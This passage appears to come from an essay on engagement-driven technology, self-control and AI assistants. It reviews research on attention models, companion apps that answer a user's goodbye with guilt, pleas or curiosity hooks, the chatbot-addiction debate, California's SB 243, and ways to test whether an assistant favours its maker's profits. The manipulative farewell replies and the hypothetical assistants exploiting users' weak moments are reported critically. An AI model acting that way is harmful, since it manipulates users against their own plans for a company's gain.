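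Kleinberg and colleagues note that engagement and welfare can also diverge when people take longer to get what they came for. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A chatbot that spread a simple answer over ten messages would have the same effect.

The user in this model leaves in time because she predicts her own sessions correctly. Suppose instead that she believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.75. She expects to gain 1, so she opens the app, watches five episodes on average and loses 1. If she never learns, she keeps coming back, and the company doesn't get the warning that her leaving would have given it. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave profit out of the model. A company that earned money from those five episodes would have less reason to look for her mistake.

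### What it takes to steer the algorithm

A user who knows that an algorithm is designed to hold her attention can try to train it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead she must look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, system 2 decides whether to accept what the algorithm offers, and system 1 determines how long she stays. The algorithm offers whatever it predicts will keep her longest.

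Suppose a recommendation algorithm can offer a user either a gripping series or a calm documentary. She gets a reward of 10 from the documentary and 8 from the series, but she spends longer watching the series. Enough other users prefer the series that the algorithm offers it first. If she accepts, it keeps offering the series and she gets 8 each time. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time, but her refusal distinguishes her from the users who prefer the series, so the algorithm offers her the documentary from then on and she gets 10 each time.

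Let γ be the weight she gives to the next offer compared with the present one. Always accepting is worth r(a)/(1 − γ) to her, and refusing the series is worth γ × r(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b). Shirali calls 1/(1 − γ) her effective horizon, which is roughly the number of offers she takes into account. In those terms, she should refuse if

1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)).

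With rewards of 10 and 8, her horizon has to exceed 10/(10 − 8) = 5 steps. Over five offers, always accepting gives her 5 × 8 = 40 and refusing once gives her 4 × 10 = 40, so she gains from refusing only if she looks further ahead than that. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the series every time. The condition gets harder to meet as the two rewards get closer. If the series were worth 9.5 to her, she would need a horizon of more than 20 steps.

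A "not interested" button can reduce this burden. Suppose that pressing it takes effort worth 1, and that the series holds her twice as long as the documentary. (Shirali writes the expected time with an item as 1/α, so the ratio of the two alphas is 0.5.) The button tells the algorithm what kind of user she is, but it would still offer her the series if she accepted it more than half the time, because the series would hold her longer on average. She therefore presses the button and accepts the series just under half the time. This gives her about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 at the first step, where a flat refusal gave her nothing. The horizon she needs falls to

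(10 − 3)/(10 − 8) = 3.5 steps.

The saving depends on how easy the button is to use, and the company that profits from her attention decides where to put it. If pressing the button took effort worth 3, she would need a horizon of 4.5 steps. If it took effort worth 4, the button would not help at all.

Shirali gives two hypothetical examples involving chatbots. The first charges for each call. A student may benefit from a long conversation, so her interests match the company's, but an engineer who wants a quick answer would prefer a short one. The second is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming their feelings, even if this delays their progress. The person decides whether to open the conversation, impulse determines how long it lasts, and the algorithm chooses the default style for weeks of sessions.

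The model assumes that the user knows how rewarding each option is and that her interests don't change during a session. It also assumes that the algorithm has information on how every type of user behaves. If there are enough users like her, the algorithm may offer the documentary even if she sacrifices nothing.

The most doubtful assumption for the Thursday request is that system 2 controls the decision to start, because that is the decision a present-biased user gets wrong. She might refuse the series at lunchtime and accept it at 11.30 p.m., and an algorithm that recorded the times of her answers could learn when to offer it.

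### Selling plans to people who won't keep them

Companies can also make money from the patient self. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied the records of more than 7,000 members of American health clubs. Members on a monthly contract that cost over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Some may have wanted the contract as a commitment device, because it made each extra visit free. But many seem to have overestimated how often they would go.

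An AI tutor sold by yearly subscription could profit in the same way. A customer who signs up in January and stops using it in February costs the company almost nothing to serve, so the company would lose money by helping her keep to her study plan. This is only a possibility, since the gym records don't cover how people use AI tutors.

Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi's *Exploiting Naïveté about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (2010) explains why competition may not protect such customers. In their model, lenders offer cheap credit to anyone who repays quickly and charge large penalties for delay. Borrowers who overestimate their self-control take the loan for its cheap terms and then pay the penalties. Lenders compete by making the cheap terms more attractive, which draws in more of these borrowers. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that banning large penalties for putting off small repayments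 can make borrowers better off.

A company could use the same method with a bedtime. Suppose an assistant offers a Friday fine to the user who overestimates her β as 0.7. She predicts that any fine above 0.57 will stop her from watching, because 6 − 0.7 × (8 + 0.57) is about 0, but it would actually take a fine above 2. A company that kept the money would earn the most by setting the fine just below 2. She would sign up expecting never to pay, then watch every Thursday and pay almost 2 each time. In the Philippine trials, forfeited deposits went to charity, so the bank had no such reason to choose penalties that would fail. There is no evidence that any AI company sells a device like this, but a rule against companies keeping the fines would cost honest ones little.

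Streaks are a subtler case. Language-learning apps such as Duolingo count how many days in a row someone has practised, which helps people who want to practise every day. But suppose a user said only that she wanted to learn Spanish, and the assistant proposed a daily check-in. After three months she may open the app just before midnight to save the streak, learn nothing, and go to bed late. The company can say its nightly reminder helps her keep to her plan, although its assistant proposed the part that earns the company money. She could protect herself by setting a goal for what she wants to be able to do, such as holding a conversation by June, and asking the assistant to drop any habit that doesn't help her reach it.

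A stored plan also shows when someone is likely to give in. A company can infer from the rule "not after 11 p.m., even if I ask" that she expects to be tempted after eleven. At noon she would pay nothing to have the ban lifted that night, but at 11.30 she would pay up to 1.2 on the spot, or up to 2 on next week's bill. A company could time a "just this once" offer to arrive then. This use of plans is possible but not documented, though companion apps already time appeals to another revealing moment, when a user says goodbye.

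### Chatbots that discourage people from leaving

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

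PolyBuzz did this in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5, an average of 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did it, so a companion app can evidently let users leave. The audit can't show that the other companies intended these replies, though, and on some of the apps users create the characters.

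De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
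|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The hint made people curious, and other replies made them angry enough to answer back, but enjoyment was not why they stayed. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after an appeal, the person said again that they meant to leave. Many people also replied out of politeness, even when the companion had written that it was grabbing their arm.

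The last column suggests that customers would punish apps for the crude appeals but not for the most effective one, the hint, which made people no more likely to leave the app than a neutral farewell did. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on an established relationship.

The extra time was short, averaging under a minute and a half. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had no other reason to leave. Only 11 to 23 per cent of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined included a goodbye, although more than half of the longest ones did. When users close the app without saying goodbye, the companion has no chance to reply.

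Someone who is trying to leave for good may face a stronger appeal. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a message in which Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared" along with their chats and memories. This was a fixed message on the company's own page, not a companion's improvised reply.

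### Whether heavy chatbot use is an addiction

Shen and colleagues argue that some people are addicted to chatbots. They compared 334 Reddit entries about addictive use with six signs of behavioural addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed. The signs are thinking about the activity constantly, using it to change one's mood, needing more of it, feeling bad without it, letting it interfere with life, and relapsing after trying to cut down.

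They found three patterns. Some people were absorbed in role-play, some treated a chatbot as a friend or partner, and some couldn't stop asking it questions. In all three, people got exactly what they wanted from the chatbot with almost no effort. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, UBC's article about the study, reports that one person kept deleting an app and downloading it again, and that another had chest pain when not chatting.

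In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue that heavy chatbot use should be called an addiction only if there is convincing evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and difficulty functioning. They think research hasn't provided that evidence. Researchers had already made at least four questionnaires to measure "ChatGPT addiction" by adapting the criteria for drug use. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues warn that labelling a common habit as a disorder could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool.

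A review published in 2026 supports their caution. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction. According to the review, chatbot use becomes a problem when someone loses control over it, lets it crowd out the rest of life, or continues despite real harm, but going to a chatbot for reassurance isn't a disorder in itself. The review didn't cover every relevant study, and the researchers had lost detailed records of their original search.

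On the other side, Stahl, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Big tech, the state, or you?*, see preliminary evidence that AI has harmful addictive properties and ask who is responsible. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), a commentary on that research, accepts that the science is unsettled but gives technology companies the most important role. These companies have the usage data that could show which features worsen the problem, and they gain from heavier use.

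The Reddit entries are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and that their work or relationships suffer. The entries can't show how common this is, because Shen and colleagues found them by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and the researchers themselves describe such cases as relatively rare. Most people who finished the fourteen-day abstention trial stayed off AI assistants throughout, though they were mainly practical users and were paid to stop. So the evidence fits a serious problem for a minority better than a general addiction among users. A study that followed a representative sample for a year, and recorded failed attempts to cut down as well as hours of use, would show how large that minority is.

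The label "addiction" matters to an assistant mainly because, on Parfit's view, addiction can justify holding someone to an earlier plan even when they object. But even if the user isn't addicted, they can still lose sleep every Thursday, and a company can still profit from their ordinary present bias.

### Break reminders, companion laws and separate plan-keepers

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest a break during long sessions. The company said it cared less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. It said it also looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. When it announced plans for advertisements in January 2026, it repeated that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic has said it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a good friend is.

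Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives some support to counting return visits as a measure of success, because in it system 2 decides whether to open the app. But the naive user who expected to gain 1 and lost 1 also came back. A company that measured its success by daily returns could keep its promise about time spent and still build a product that people returned to out of habit.

The model also shows when a reminder to take a break helps. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with little value that doesn't hook system 1, so it gives system 2 a chance to leave. One user in the earlier table watches four episodes and gains nothing. If one item in ten is replaced with a break that has no value and leaves her interest in the series unchanged, her session falls to 3.7 items, including the breaks, and her benefit rises from 0 to about 0.28. For a user who never gets hooked, the same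 breaks reduce the benefit from 2 to about 1.78. Reminders therefore help some users and annoy others, and even the users they help regain only a little of the benefit they lost to the hooks.

A reminder based on session length can also come at the wrong time. If the user opens the assistant at 11.30 p.m., she has already broken her rule, but her session has just begun. An assistant that knows her plan could remind her at the right moment.

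California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a person's social needs. If a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, the operator must make clear that they aren't. When the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. An early draft would have required operators to take steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement.

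As passed, the law does little about the practices that De Freitas and colleagues found. A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and still plead with an adult to stay, and the hint in their experiment worked in seconds rather than hours. The law also exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as productivity or customer service, so it may not cover an assistant that manages someone's evenings. Karen Shen, lead author on the Reddit study, told UBC that companies' recent safeguards are a step in the right direction but "not enough", because so many design features and personal circumstances contribute to the problem.

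A more thorough remedy is for the user to leave her plan with someone who doesn't profit when she breaks it, as British gamblers do with Gamstop. She could register her bedtime rule with an independent service, and the streaming company's assistant would have to check with that service before starting an episode.

But the independent service would need an income. If it charged a monthly fee, it would profit from customers who never learned to manage without it, or who forgot to cancel. It would also hold a record of people's weaknesses that other companies would pay to see. A service funded by a levy on streaming companies, and legally banned from selling its records, would avoid both problems. That would be a lot of regulation for something as minor as a bedtime, but it makes more sense for gambling, borrowing and savings.

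An independent developer can also misunderstand what a user wants. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a well-meaning outsider, such as the maker of a browser plug-in that reorders a user's feed, would have to favour whatever held her attention if it knew only her behaviour. The service would do better because she had told it her plan.

### How to test whose side a product takes

A company could start by publishing the measures it uses to decide which product changes to keep. If it drops every change that shortens sessions, we can't learn much from its statements about well-being. It could also disclose whether the staff who set prices and advertisements can see users' stored plans, and how much of its revenue comes from use that breaks those plans. A streaming company, for instance, could easily add up its revenue from advertisements shown after the bedtimes its users set for themselves.

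Kleinberg and colleagues suggest experiments that would provide other evidence. A company could insert breaks for a random selection of users. If many of them left as soon as a break appeared, something other than interest had been keeping them there. The company could also turn autoplay on and see which programmes gained the most viewing, since those are probably the hardest to stop watching. Or it could ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. But it shouldn't simply try to minimise the difference, because there would also be no difference if nobody used the product.

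These tests need the company's cooperation, but an outsider could test an assistant directly by giving it plans that differ in who profits from them. Some simulated users, like those in the farewell audit, could ask for help using the company's product less, and others for help using it more. All of them would later use the same words to ask to abandon their plans. Suppose the assistant agreed to abandon 60 per cent of the plans to use the product less but only 20 per cent of the plans to use it more. The gap could come from bias towards the company, or the assistant might just be more lenient about plans to give something up.

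The tester could check by repeating the experiment with a rival company's product. If the assistant again gave way on 60 and 20 per cent, its leniency would be unrelated to its maker's income. If the figures were reversed, and it firmly held people to their plans to use the rival less, the maker's interest would be the most likely explanation. The tester would have to repeat the experiment after each major update and at different times of day, because a company could program an assistant to be impartial at noon but lenient at 11.30 p.m.
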